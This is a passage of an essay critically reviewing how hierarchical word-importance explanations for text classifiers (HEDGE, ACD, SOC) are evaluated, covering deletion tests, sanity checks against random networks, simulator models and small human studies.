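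Persuasive examples do not show how often a pattern occurs, whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier, or whether a reader learns anything from it. Singh and colleagues are careful to describe their own use of ACD to diagnose errors as anecdotal.

One reason for caution is that researchers may select unusually clear examples. Chen and colleagues call their two main examples "typical" but give no rule for choosing them. Their test set of short film reviews contains 1,821 texts, so if HEDGE produced a clear explanation for only one in a hundred, they would still have had about 18 to choose from. This kind of selection doesn't require dishonesty, since a confusing picture makes a poor illustration. Singh and colleagues took more care. Their supplement adds pictures that they selected automatically, using the rule from their human experiments, which favours reviews on which the LSTM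 and a deliberately damaged copy disagree most. The rule prevents anyone from choosing by appearance, but reviews that divide two models are unlikely to be typical.

A pattern can also hold across many examples and still mislead, if all of them come from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what single neurons in BERT respond to. They treated each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence as a neuron, and read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. Neuron 221 seemed to detect song titles when the sentences were questions from Quora, and dated historical events when they came from Wikipedia. When they came from novels, the top sentences described people pulling documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets.

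Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top results or a random draw. Both found one in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns really were in the sentences. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random mixtures of the 768 numbers, and the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text, so the patterns did not show that a neuron stood for one concept.

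That study was about neurons, not attribution scores, but hierarchical methods carry a similar risk because so many of their examples are film reviews. A visualisation in which BERT scores "not a bad" as positive is weak evidence about how it would handle "not" in a contract.

The captions in these papers also give readers the correct label, the classifier's label and often the cause of the error before they study the picture, so the picture only has to fit a result they already know. If the LSTM had correctly called the "great ensemble cast" review negative, the same two lower blocks would have seemed to explain that result equally well, because readers could say that the criticism outweighed the praise. Readers who can explain either result from the same blocks could not have used them to predict which one would occur.

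Agreement with the reader's own interpretation of the text is also a poor guide. Singh and colleagues list the phrases that ACD scored highest, such as "a pretty amazing accomplishment" (positive) and "bleak and desperate" (negative). They count these lists as further evidence for ACD because they are sensible. But a sentiment dictionary could produce equally sensible lists without using the LSTM.

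Conversely, a faithful visualisation will look wrong if the classifier relies on bad reasons. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, point out that visual inspection cannot show whether a fault lies in the model or the explanation. An auditor has to make this distinction, and ACD's odd colours for "bravura" and "emptiness" could come from either fault.

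### Comparing the picture with one from an untrained network

A single picture also gives the reader nothing to compare it with. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made such comparisons for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. In one test they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards. In the other they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces much the same map for the altered network as for the original, the map cannot be describing what the original network learned.

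Some methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals, gave nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Integrated gradients adds up the sensitivities as the image fades in from a blank. The signs of its scores soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so a person could easily have accepted the map. An edge detector, which needs no trained network, produced maps that looked much like those from some of the methods.

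*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the conclusions about particular methods. It shows that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images, and that guided backpropagation passes when each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. These results are a good reason not to rule out a method based on one test, but they don't make visual inspection more reliable, because the edge-detector maps still look convincing.

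Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the image results do not transfer directly to text, which has no outlines to show through. They used integrated gradients to score the words in film-review sentences for a BERT classifier. After they randomised just the layer nearest the output, the word scores no longer resembled the original ones.

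Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, got less reassuring results from BERT and three related models on four datasets. For each text, they listed the top-scoring quarter of the words for a trained classifier and compared that list with the lists for two other classifiers. One was a second trained copy that differed only in its random starting values, and the other had random values in its final layers. The figures are the share of words in either list that appeared in both, averaged over all models and datasets.

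| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The words highlighted by SHAP clearly depended on what the final layers had learned, while those highlighted by plain gradients did not. The first column is a problem for every method, since two classifiers that nearly always gave the same labels could still have quite different "important" words. A reader convinced by one of these highlighted texts would probably have been convinced by the other too. The treatment of signs may explain much of the difference from Kokhlikyan and colleagues' result. They kept the signs of the scores, while Zafar and colleagues ranked the gradient scores by size alone. The signs were also what changed first in the image experiments.

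Chen and colleagues report no such check for HEDGE, but one would be useful. At each step some interaction scores lowest, even if all the scores are noise, so HEDGE would produce a complete hierarchy even for an untrained network. The colours might be faint, because such a network may give the two labels similar probabilities, but rescaling the scores, as Chen and colleagues did for their comparison with ACD, could make the colours bold.

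Ju and colleagues also compared their method with a hierarchy that merges groups of words at random. In deletion tests on short film reviews, the random hierarchy did slightly better than word scores with no hierarchy. They suggest that in a short text even a random group has a fair chance of containing a meaningful combination. On the task with pairs of sentences, random merging brought almost no improvement. Sensible-looking groups are therefore especially easy to find in short reviews, which are also the source of most of the published pictures.

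*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing every finding against a randomised network. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis detected responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised BERT, whose internal numbers appear to correlate with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. An ordinary statistical correction removes this correlation, and the paper treats beating a random network as an easy test. A hierarchical visualisation that failed it would be hard to defend, even if its explanations read well.

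### Turning "not a bad" into a test

Leavitt and Morcos want explanations to lead to falsifiable claims, and they show how to strengthen a weak one. For example, the claim that neurons responding to a particular feature are the foundation of a network is too vague to test. Whether such neurons exist can be tested, but finding a few proves little. A better claim is that disabling them will lower accuracy. The strongest version also specifies on which inputs accuracy will fall, how the drop will vary with the strength of the neurons' response, and what should happen instead if a rival account is correct.

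Someone can follow the same steps to test the claim that the LSTM misses the interaction between "not" and "bad", by editing the phrase and running the classifier again. One edit deletes "not" from the original review. Another replaces "not a bad" with "a good" and then adds "not" to make "not a good". The table shows how the probability of "positive" should change under four accounts of the LSTM.

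| What the LSTM does with "not" | Delete "not" from "not a bad" | Add "not" to "a good" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | No change | No change |
| Treats it as criticism everywhere | Rises | Falls |
| Treats it as praise everywhere | Falls | Rises |
| Lets it reverse the adjective | Falls | Falls |

The first three rows are compatible with Chen and colleagues' claim, because the effect of "not" does not depend on the adjective in any of them. The fourth contradicts it, and would mean that something else in the review caused the error. For BERT, their explanation implies the fourth row, and also the stronger prediction that BERT will call the review negative once "not" is removed. Each edit takes one run of the classifier, so the test needs much less computation than producing the visualisation.

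A single review would still be too little to support a general claim about the two models. A researcher would need a few hundred reviews with negated adjectives, collected before anyone had seen their visualisations. The same reviews could also test HEDGE. If its interaction values are informative, editing the phrases with the highest values should change the output most.

Deleting "not" would be a poor test of the visualisation because HEDGE calculates the interaction by removing the same word and padding the gap, so some agreement is built in. Replacing "not" with "hardly", or "bad" with "terrible", would test it on sentences that weren't used in the calculation, and would avoid the unnatural gaps that padding leaves.

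*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to newer research that intervenes inside the model. It concludes that this research comes closer to the standard but still has structural limitations. A falsifiable claim about a fault would need a stable cause, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. The "not a bad" test meets these conditions more easily, because the intervention is a change of wording and the outcome is a probability. Passing the test would show that the picture represented the classifier accurately, but a separate test would be needed to show that readers understood the picture.

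### Posting every picture

In 2023, Ju and colleagues avoided selecting examples by posting visualisations of all the explanations in their experiment, which covered short film reviews and 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had ruled out a human study because of the scale and cost it would need.

They deserve credit for this, because anyone can check whether the printed examples are typical and look for failures the researchers might have preferred to leave out. Their doubt about small studies is also reasonable, since Chen and colleagues used nine annotators and Singh and colleagues used eleven graduate students.

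But an archive only provides material for a test. At a minute per picture, 2,000 pictures would take more than 33 hours to read, so most visitors will look at a few they choose themselves. A random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of the pictures seem sensible. That estimate would measure plausibility, but it would not show whether the pictures describe BERT correctly or whether someone who had studied them could predict what BERT would do next.

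Ju and colleagues went further in the 2022 preprint, stating that the visualisations show their explanations to be easy for people to understand, but they reported no test of this. They supplied all 2,000 pictures as supplementary material but, for convenience, printed a selection of short ones, which have the fewest rows and are the easiest to follow. Their limitations section discussed the computation required but did not mention the lack of human evaluation. They were more candid about this in the 2023 version.

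### How many papers test people

Research on explanations often relies on pictures and automatic scores. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only individual examples as evidence, and one in five evaluated the method with users. A newer survey, carried out by a language model for *Position* (2026), found user studies in 11% of papers and claims to evaluate faithfulness in 56%. The survey left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

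These shares are far above the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found, partly because their keyword search covered only titles and abstracts. The HEDGE and ACD abstracts both mention human evaluations or experiments, but the search would have missed both papers because neither abstract puts a word such as "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". The 0.7% is therefore best read as a very low estimate. Even so, in all three counts, most papers on explanations do not test them on people.

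Suh and colleagues also read the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts suggested that people had taken part in an evaluation. In 109 of them, nobody had tested the explanations on people. Some authors considered their method explainable by design, and others had only compared its output with labels people had written earlier. In many of the 109 papers, the authors implied or stated that their explanations were intuitively obvious because they were short or used ordinary language.

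The papers that did test people varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. In many, participants did little more than say whether they found the method explainable, or chose between it and a clearly worse alternative.

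## The case for measuring explanations without people

Supporters of automatic scores think that even a good human study would not show whether an explanation describes the classifier correctly, which is the first thing an auditor needs to know. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's judgements measure only plausibility, and they also reject tests that use human-supplied labels. An explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a test built on correct labels favours explanations that match what the model should have done.

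Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* how far a model can depart from human expectations. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then gave it the passages and answer options with the questions left blank. It kept its original answer 64% of the time. Most people would expect the question to matter, so they would probably give a low rating to a faithful explanation that gave it little weight.

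Human studies are also slow. In *ALMANACS*, by Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), ten people spent 40 hours each to complete a total of 1,848 prediction tasks, or about 13 minutes per task. At that pace, people would need about 3,900 hours to answer the benchmark's 18,000 test questions for a single explanation method. A developer who depends on such studies can't tune a method's settings automatically, because every setting needs a new study. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that an earlier study could train its participants on only 16 or 32 examples, and that most of the differences it found between explanation methods were too small to distinguish from noise. A model used in place of the participants can learn from thousands of examples.

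Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, go furthest in putting automatic tests first. They consider human evaluation not necessarily required at this stage, and they would not show people any explanation that fails a faithfulness test, because it could hide a model's flaws. This order is sensible, since there is little point in finding out how well people read an explanation that misdescribes the model, but it requires automatic tests that can identify such explanations.

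### Deleting the top-scored words

The usual automatic check is the deletion test. If an explanation has found the words that drove a prediction, removing them should make the classifier less confident. Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE this way, using a measure called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve":

AOPC(k) = (1/N) × sum over N texts of [ p(full text) − p(text without its top k% of words) ]

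Here p is the probability of the label the classifier gave the full text, and higher scores are better. Despite the name, this version is an average fall at one value of k, not an area. A second measure, log-odds, replaces the words with padding symbols and compares the probabilities as a ratio:

log-odds(r) = (1/N) × sum over N texts of log [ p(text with its top r% of words padded) / p(full text) ]

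More negative log-odds scores are better. In the invented example, removing "not" from "not bad" cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. That contributes 0.8 to AOPC and, if padding has the same effect as deletion, −2.2 to log-odds. Removing "bad" contributes only 0.5 and −0.8, so an explanation that ranks "not" first scores better on both measures.

Chen and colleagues also devised a cohesion score for phrases. It takes the highest-scoring phrase in a hierarchy, scatters its words at random through the rest of the text, and records how far the probability falls, averaged over 100 shuffles. Words that work together as a phrase should lose their effect when separated.

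HEDGE scored best on all three measures. When a fifth of the words were removed from short film reviews classified by BERT, its AOPC was 0.479, against 0.464 for leave-one-out and 0.134 for LIME. The log-odds scores, in the same order, were −0.862, −0.723 and −0.186. Cohesion was measured on an LSTM for HEDGE and ACD only. HEDGE scored 0.020 to ACD's 0.015 on short reviews, and 0.050 to 0.038 on long ones.

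On short reviews, scattering HEDGE's best phrase lowered the LSTM's confidence by half a percentage point more than scattering ACD's. The cohesion score is not adjusted for phrase length, and a method that picks longer phrases will disturb more of the text. The score also depends on word order, so a classifier that treated "not" and "bad" as a pair wherever they appeared would get a score of zero for "not bad", however strongly the two words interacted.

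Ju and colleagues later ran deletion tests on their own hierarchies, which can group words that are not neighbours. They used BERT on short film reviews and on pairs of sentences, and averaged the results over two ways of removing words and two amounts of removal. Deletion lowered the probability by an average of 68.5 percentage points with their hierarchical version of LIME, compared with 62.5 for ordinary LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE, 52.5 for leave-one-out and 47.9 for ACD. Ordinary LIME, which has no hierarchy, therefore did better than both older hierarchical methods, HEDGE and ACD, although one of them had easily outperformed it three years before.

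### Why LIME went from last to near the top

Three papers report AOPC for BERT on short film reviews with 20% of the words deleted, so their results can be compared.

| Paper | HEDGE | Leave-one-out | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | 0.479 | 0.464 | 0.134 |
| Ju and colleagues, 2021 | 0.466 | 0.541 | not tested |
| Ju and colleagues, 2023 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.558 |

HEDGE's score hardly changes, but LIME's quadruples. Because LIME had done nearly as well as HEDGE on their LSTM, Chen and colleagues concluded that LIME is not fully capable of interpreting a network as deep as BERT. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues also used BERT. Pruthi and colleagues used BERT too, and found LIME the best of seven methods on two tests of this kind with long film reviews.

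The most likely cause is a difference in how each team ran LIME. LIME estimates its scores from shortened copies of the text, and the scores are noisy if there are too few copies. Ju and colleagues used 2,000 copies per review and averaged three runs. Chen and colleagues give no number. BERT takes longer to run than an LSTM, so they may have used fewer copies to save time, but this is a guess. A reader of the 2020 paper alone would have dismissed LIME, which ranks above HEDGE in the 2023 paper.

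It is also unclear whether HEDGE beats leave-one-out. HEDGE leads by 0.015 in the first paper, trails by 0.075 in the second and leads by 0.021 in the third. The tests differed. In 2023, for example, leave-one-out replaced the missing word with padding instead of closing the gap, and the test could remove whole groups from a hierarchy. If details like these can reverse the order, a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 is weak evidence that one method describes BERT better.

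### What a deletion test favours

Such details matter because, as Ju and colleagues argued in 2021, a deletion test that removes a single word and records the fall in probability is the same calculation as leave-one-out. The test is therefore itself an attribution method, and a high score means that it agrees with the method being tested. Chen and colleagues had found that leave-one-out beat HEDGE when they removed only a few words, and they suspected that this was because leave-one-out chooses words in a way that matches the measure.

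The 2021 paper demonstrated the problem by comparing three methods under different ways of altering the text. The third method, input marginalisation, scores a word by replacing it with likely alternatives predicted by BERT. Higher values are better in every row.

| How the test alters the text | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top-scored words | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.477 |
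| Replaces them with words BERT suggests | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.391 |
| Pads the low-scored words instead | 0.935 | 0.978 | 0.928 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. The researchers designed the last test to suit HEDGE, which scores a phrase by padding everything around it. They conclude that nobody should use these tests to compare attribution methods. That seems right when methods score similarly. A method that did badly under every kind of removal would still be suspect, because the words it rated as important would make little difference to the model whatever replaced them.

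Deleting words, like HEDGE's padding, leaves texts unlike the classifier's training data, and Pruthi and colleagues object to deletion measures for this reason. Replacing the words with likely alternatives gives more natural texts, but a measure that does this favours marginalisation.

Deletion tests have a more basic problem when applied to hierarchical explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to the assumption, which they don't endorse, that different parts of a text contribute independently to the classifier's prediction. Hierarchical explanations exist because that assumption is false.

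Chen and colleagues' version of the test can give a low score to a useful hierarchy, because it uses only the word scores in the bottom row. Suppose the invented classifier is given "not bad film", and "film" never changes its output. HEDGE scores "film" at 0, "not" at −0.2 and "bad" at −0.8, so the test deletes "film" first and records no fall. Leave-one-out ranks "not" first, and the test records a fall of 0.8. Yet HEDGE's picture would show "not bad" as a strongly positive block, which is the information a reader needs.

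Ju and colleagues' 2023 version does use the groups. It removes the highest-scoring ones until it reaches its limit on removed words, skipping any group that is too large. This may partly explain why, on short film reviews, even their random merging slightly outscored flat leave-one-out.

Leave-one-out scores a group by removing it, which is almost the same as what the test does. A hierarchy for a 20-word review adds 19 groups to the 20 single words, and the test picks the best of them to delete. Some of the improvement from flat to hierarchical scores could therefore come from having more candidates. That can't explain all of the improvement, because groups chosen for their interactions beat random groups on both tasks, and random merging gave almost no gain on the sentence pairs.

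Even a perfect deletion test would not measure how readable a visualisation is. If a designer drew the same scored groups once as a clear tree and once as an unreadable tangle, AOPC would be identical. Sun and colleagues try to capture readability with a complexity measure, which treats an explanation as simpler when a few large scores dominate. But that measure also uses only the scores, so it would be the same for both drawings.

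### Models trained on the explanations

Another approach replaces the human reader with a model. Pruthi and colleagues train "student" models to imitate a "teacher", here a BERT classifier of film reviews. During training, some students get only the teacher's labels, while others also get the tenth of the words that an explanation method scored highest. If the explanations contain useful information about the teacher, the second group should predict its labels on new reviews more accurately.

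The students get no explanations for the new reviews, because an explanation can reveal the teacher's label. To show this, the researchers made a trivial explanation that highlights the first tenth of a review if the label is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. A student who saw those highlights in the test could score 100% without learning anything about the teacher's reasons.

The table shows how often two kinds of student agreed with the teacher. The researchers trained the BERT student to direct its attention to the highlighted words. The LSTM student had no attention mechanism, so it learned to predict the highlights as an extra task. "Attention" in the first column means highlights taken from the weights BERT uses to combine information from different words.

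| Highlights seen in training | BERT student, 2,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Trivial code for the label | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 95.2% | 78.1% |

LIME scored best on the deletion test but did not help the BERT student. Pruthi and colleagues attribute its success on deletion to its learning scores from texts with missing words, which the deletion test also uses. Across all their students and tasks, the deletion and student rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.39, where 1 means identical order.

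The LSTM results are less encouraging than the paper's summary of them. Attention highlights raised agreement by 7 points, but random highlights raised it by 4.7 and the trivial code by 6.3. The paper does not mark either of the last two gains as statistically significant, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from having an extra task to learn, whatever the highlights contained. The BERT student gives better evidence because random highlights did not help it.

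Explanations may also help a machine student for reasons that don't apply to people. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed scores from different methods into the attention mechanism of student translation models, and scores derived from attention were again among the most helpful. They then trained a separate network to reproduce each method's scores, and the scores it reproduced better had helped the students more. A student's gain may therefore partly measure how easily a network of the same type can learn the scores.

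Sun and colleagues' 2024 experiment, also a chapter of Sun's 2026 thesis, comes closest to testing groups of words. They compared highlights of single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases on two tasks that require comparing two texts: fact-checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each kind of highlight, they trained an "agent" model to predict the original model's labels, keeping the number of different highlighted words equal. Phrase pairs helped the agent most in 9 of 12 comparisons. Their largest gain over an agent with no explanations was 7.9 points of F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

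This supports the idea that phrases carry information single words do not. However, the agents also saw the explanations during the test. Sun and colleagues consider this safe because highlights only mark words already in the text, but the trivial code shows that the choice of words can reveal the label. Their deletion tests also gave mixed results, as single words did best most often when the test removed the highlighted words, and phrase pairs did best most often when it kept only those words. Phrase pairs are also not hierarchies, since they don't show how smaller groups build up into larger ones.

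Sun and colleagues argue that human participants are unnecessary for now. They write that automated simulatability correlates strongly with human studies, and they cite Pruthi and colleagues. But when Pruthi and colleagues tried a small version of their test on people, the group that saw random highlights scored highest. The results varied too much between participants to show that the models' ranking is wrong for people, but they don't confirm it either.

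### Simulators that already know the answer

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models, which need no further training, in place of human readers. In ALMANACS, GPT-4 predicted how two smaller language models would answer yes-or-no questions about invented scenarios, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. For each question, it saw ten similar ones with the smaller model's answers, either alone or with explanations. Mills and colleagues chose questions with no correct answer, so that GPT-4 could not predict the smaller model's answer just by working out the right one. They also put new phrases into the test scenarios, so that it could not just copy the answer from the most similar example.

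They measured the gap between GPT-4's predicted probabilities and the real ones, where zero is a perfect match. Without explanations, the average gap was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With four kinds of explanation, including lists of the words that scored highest by attention or integrated gradients, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. None of the explanations clearly reduced the average gap.

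To check whether GPT-4 could use any explanation at all, the researchers built an artificial model whose workings they knew and wrote accurate explanations of it. A vague description cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use good information, at least about a simple model. A smaller check with human predictors agreed with the overall result, though not on every topic. ALMANACS did not include hierarchies, but its result is a reason not to assume that a list of important words helps anyone predict what a model will do.

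Text classification lacks the protection that Mills and colleagues built in, because a film review usually has a correct label. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested language models as simulators of text classifiers, with explanations that included LIME scores. The classifier had mislabelled half of their test examples, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators given only the task and the class names scored above 70%. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without access to any of its decisions.

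Adding explanations produced only small gains with most of the simulators, and the clearest gains came from a dataset of easily confused emotions. On long film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label almost every time, whatever else was in the prompt. They seem to have labelled the reviews on their own instead of predicting the classifier's output. The quality of an explanation also sometimes made no difference. Simulators scored 71.2% on one group of professions with either of two explanation methods, although one described the class "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

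Poché and colleagues showed that trying to fix this by renaming the classes Class_0 and Class_1 creates a new shortcut. They added a fake explanation that only named the class behind each code, and it beat every real method of its kind, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a fake in every test, using several simulators, and choosing more examples that the classifier gets wrong.

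*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) at least separates the simulator's prior knowledge from the explanation's contribution. The simulator is given a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation is credited only with the improvement. Sentiment classification may leave little room for improvement, because a simulator that already classifies film reviews almost perfectly will mostly err where the classifier behaves oddly, and those are the cases an auditor cares about most.

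Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) make the most modest proposal, and perhaps the most convincing, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a model on the same information that participants in a planned study would see, and use its accuracy to decide which explanations are worth showing to people. In their experiments on three kinds of task, large differences between the trained models matched large differences between people. They intend the method to inform human studies, not replace them, and it leaves out how the explanation is displayed. A trained model would receive a HEDGE hierarchy as a list of phrases and numbers, while a person has to find the row where "not bad" changes colour.

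## What the human studies of hierarchical explanations measured

Three of the papers that introduced hierarchical methods tested them on people. Singh and colleagues ran two experiments on ACD, Jin and colleagues ran one on SOC and SCD, and Chen and colleagues ran one on HEDGE. Two other papers present classifiers with built-in explanations that go beyond single words. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) builds explanations from words, sentences and topics, while *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses phrases.

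All five papers report that people did better with the new explanations or rated them more highly. But the tasks differed widely, and only Singh and colleagues compared a hierarchy with flat word scores from the same method.

| Study | People | Task | Closest sense of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, first task | 11 graduate students | Say which of two models is more accurate | Finding faults |
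| Singh and colleagues, second task | The same 11 | Rank pictures by the trust they inspire | Liking or trusting |
| Jin and colleagues | Number not reported | Rank pictures by the trust they inspire | Liking or trusting |
| Chen and colleagues | 9 crowd workers | Guess the model's label from a phrase | Predicting, in a weak form |
| Yan and colleagues | 3 computer science graduates | Rate explanations from 1 to 5 | Mostly liking |
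| Rajagopal and colleagues, first task | 14 graduate students | Rate and compare explanations | Liking or trusting |
| Rajagopal and colleagues, second task | 3 judges | Guess the model's label with and without an explanation | Predicting |

None of these tasks checked whether people could correctly report what an explanation had shown them.

### Telling a damaged model from an intact one

Singh and colleagues made a worse copy of their film-review LSTM by shuffling a quarter of its weights, which cut accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. They then asked 11 graduate students at their own university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class, to tell the two models apart. Each question covered two reviews and showed a visualisation from each model for each review. One model had labelled the first review correctly and the other had labelled the second correctly, so students could not tell the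 models apart by counting correct labels.

This is a useful test because students can do well only if the pictures reflect real differences between the models. If a method ignored the model and coloured words by their dictionary meaning, both models would get the same pictures, and students could only guess. The task also resembles an audit, since students have to notice that something is wrong with one model, but the resemblance is limited. Anyone with labelled reviews can measure accuracy directly, and shuffling weights may produce scattered odd scores, which could be easier to spot than a systematic fault such as misreading "not".

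The students answered the same questions with four kinds of picture: the ACD hierarchy, and scores from contextual decomposition, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blanks out part of a text and measures how much the model's output falls. On film reviews, they beat chance only with ACD and contextual decomposition. ACD's leads over integrated gradients and occlusion were statistically significant, but its lead over contextual decomposition was not.

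Only the last comparison bears on whether the hierarchy helps. The bottom row of an ACD picture shows contextual decomposition scores for single words, so the picture is roughly the flat explanation with extra rows on top. Integrated gradients and occlusion also score the words differently, so ACD could beat them because of its scores even if the extra rows contributed nothing.

The experiment was too small to say much about the extra rows either way. Eleven students answered three questions with each method, which gives 33 judgements per method. For a true success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

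1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 33) ≈ 0.17

or 17 percentage points in each direction. Two methods would have to differ by about 20 points to reach significance, even on the one-sided test that Singh and colleagues used, and the experiment would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. The result for ACD and contextual decomposition is therefore compatible with no benefit from the hierarchy and also with a fairly large one.

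Even these margins are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 33 judgements were independent, but all 11 students saw the same three pairs of reviews. If one ACD picture contained a giveaway phrase, all 11 might get that question right, which would raise an otherwise chance-level score by about 17 percentage points. The same three pairs also appeared with every method, in random order, so a student could remember an answer from an earlier picture. That would make the methods look more alike than they are.

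Singh and colleagues used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, and only sentences of 5 to 20 words so that the pictures would be easy to display. The study therefore doesn't show how students would do with ordinary reviews or longer ones.

### Ranking pictures by trust

In the second task, the same students saw all four pictures of a single prediction and ranked them by how much each made them trust the model, repeating this for three film reviews. ACD came first, and its lead over each of the other methods, including contextual decomposition, had a p-value below 0.005. This means that a difference at least as large would occur less than 0.5% of the time if the methods were really equal. Of all the results in the five papers, this one most clearly favours a hierarchy over flat scores on text.

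This result fits poorly with a remark that Singh and colleagues make just before reporting it. They write that, as in the first task, the hierarchy helped only on ImageNet, a set of photographs that the students also judged. That is truer of the first task than of the trust rankings. Even on photographs, ACD's leads in the first task had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15, which Singh and colleagues call only "statistically suggestive". In their 2021 account of the experiment, they still describe ACD as substantially better on photographs but leave out those p-values and the trust rankings.

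Readers' trust can rise whether or not they have understood anything, and the instructions here encouraged trust. Students read that every picture came from "the good model", and all the predictions they saw were correct. The researchers also had a damaged model but did not ask students to rank its pictures. If students had ranked ACD first for that model too, their rankings would have reflected a preference for detailed pictures, regardless of the model's quality.

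The students could also have guessed which method was new, since ACD's pictures of reviews had several rows and its inventors worked at the same university. There is no sign that any student ranked ACD higher to please the inventors, but a ranking of this kind does little to prevent that.

Jin and colleagues asked people the same question about their own methods. For film reviews classified by BERT, subjects ranked pictures from SOC, SCD, ACD and GradSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP. They ranked SOC above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). In the second part, an LSTM labelled relations between people and organisations, and subjects preferred SCD to both contextual decomposition and a simple method that feeds only the phrase to the classifier (p < 0.000001 for each).

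None of this compares a hierarchy with a flat explanation. For each review, Jin and colleagues drew all four methods' scores on the same tree, so the subjects were choosing between differently coloured versions of one hierarchy.

The study does bear on a narrower part of the proponents' argument, that people benefit from seeing how words combine. GradSHAP is additive, so its block for "not bad" always shows the sum of the scores for "not" and "bad". A SOC block can show a different score, and the subjects' preference for SOC could mean that they valued seeing how the words interact.

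The subjects may simply have liked colours that matched their own reading of the review. Jin and colleagues compared each method's phrase scores for BERT with human ratings of the same phrases, and found correlations of 0.66 for SOC, 0.60 for GradSHAP and 0.37 for ACD. Agreement with human opinion could explain why SOC came first. But if nothing else mattered, ACD should have come last, and the p-values suggest that SOC's lead over ACD was smaller than its lead over GradSHAP. Perhaps the subjects did care about combinations, though p-values are a rough guide to the size of a difference.

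Jin and colleagues don't report how many people took part, so it is hard to conclude more from their result. A tiny p-value can come from a large difference among a few people, a small difference among many, or an analysis that treats repeated rankings by one person as if they came from different people.

### Guessing the label from a phrase

Chen and colleagues gave people a task that looks more like a test of understanding. Nine workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, guessed how a model had labelled 100 randomly chosen film reviews. For each explanation method, the workers saw the highest-scoring word or phrase and the full review. They could answer "positive", "negative" or, if they couldn't tell, "N/A". The sample question used the review "Not a bad movie at all!", in which the phrase "bad movie" suggests a negative label and "not a bad" suggests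 a positive one.

The score is the share of guesses that matched the label given by the model, here an LSTM.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| SampleShapley | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | 0.75 |
| C-Shapley | 0.73 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

The workers saw each phrase without the rest of the hierarchy. Chen and colleagues thought the very long phrases that HEDGE and ACD sometimes choose were unsuitable for the workers, so they limited every phrase to five words. The 0.89 therefore measures HEDGE's choice of phrase. It does not include the benefit that the published pictures are supposed to offer, which comes from seeing "not" and "bad" change colour as they merge.

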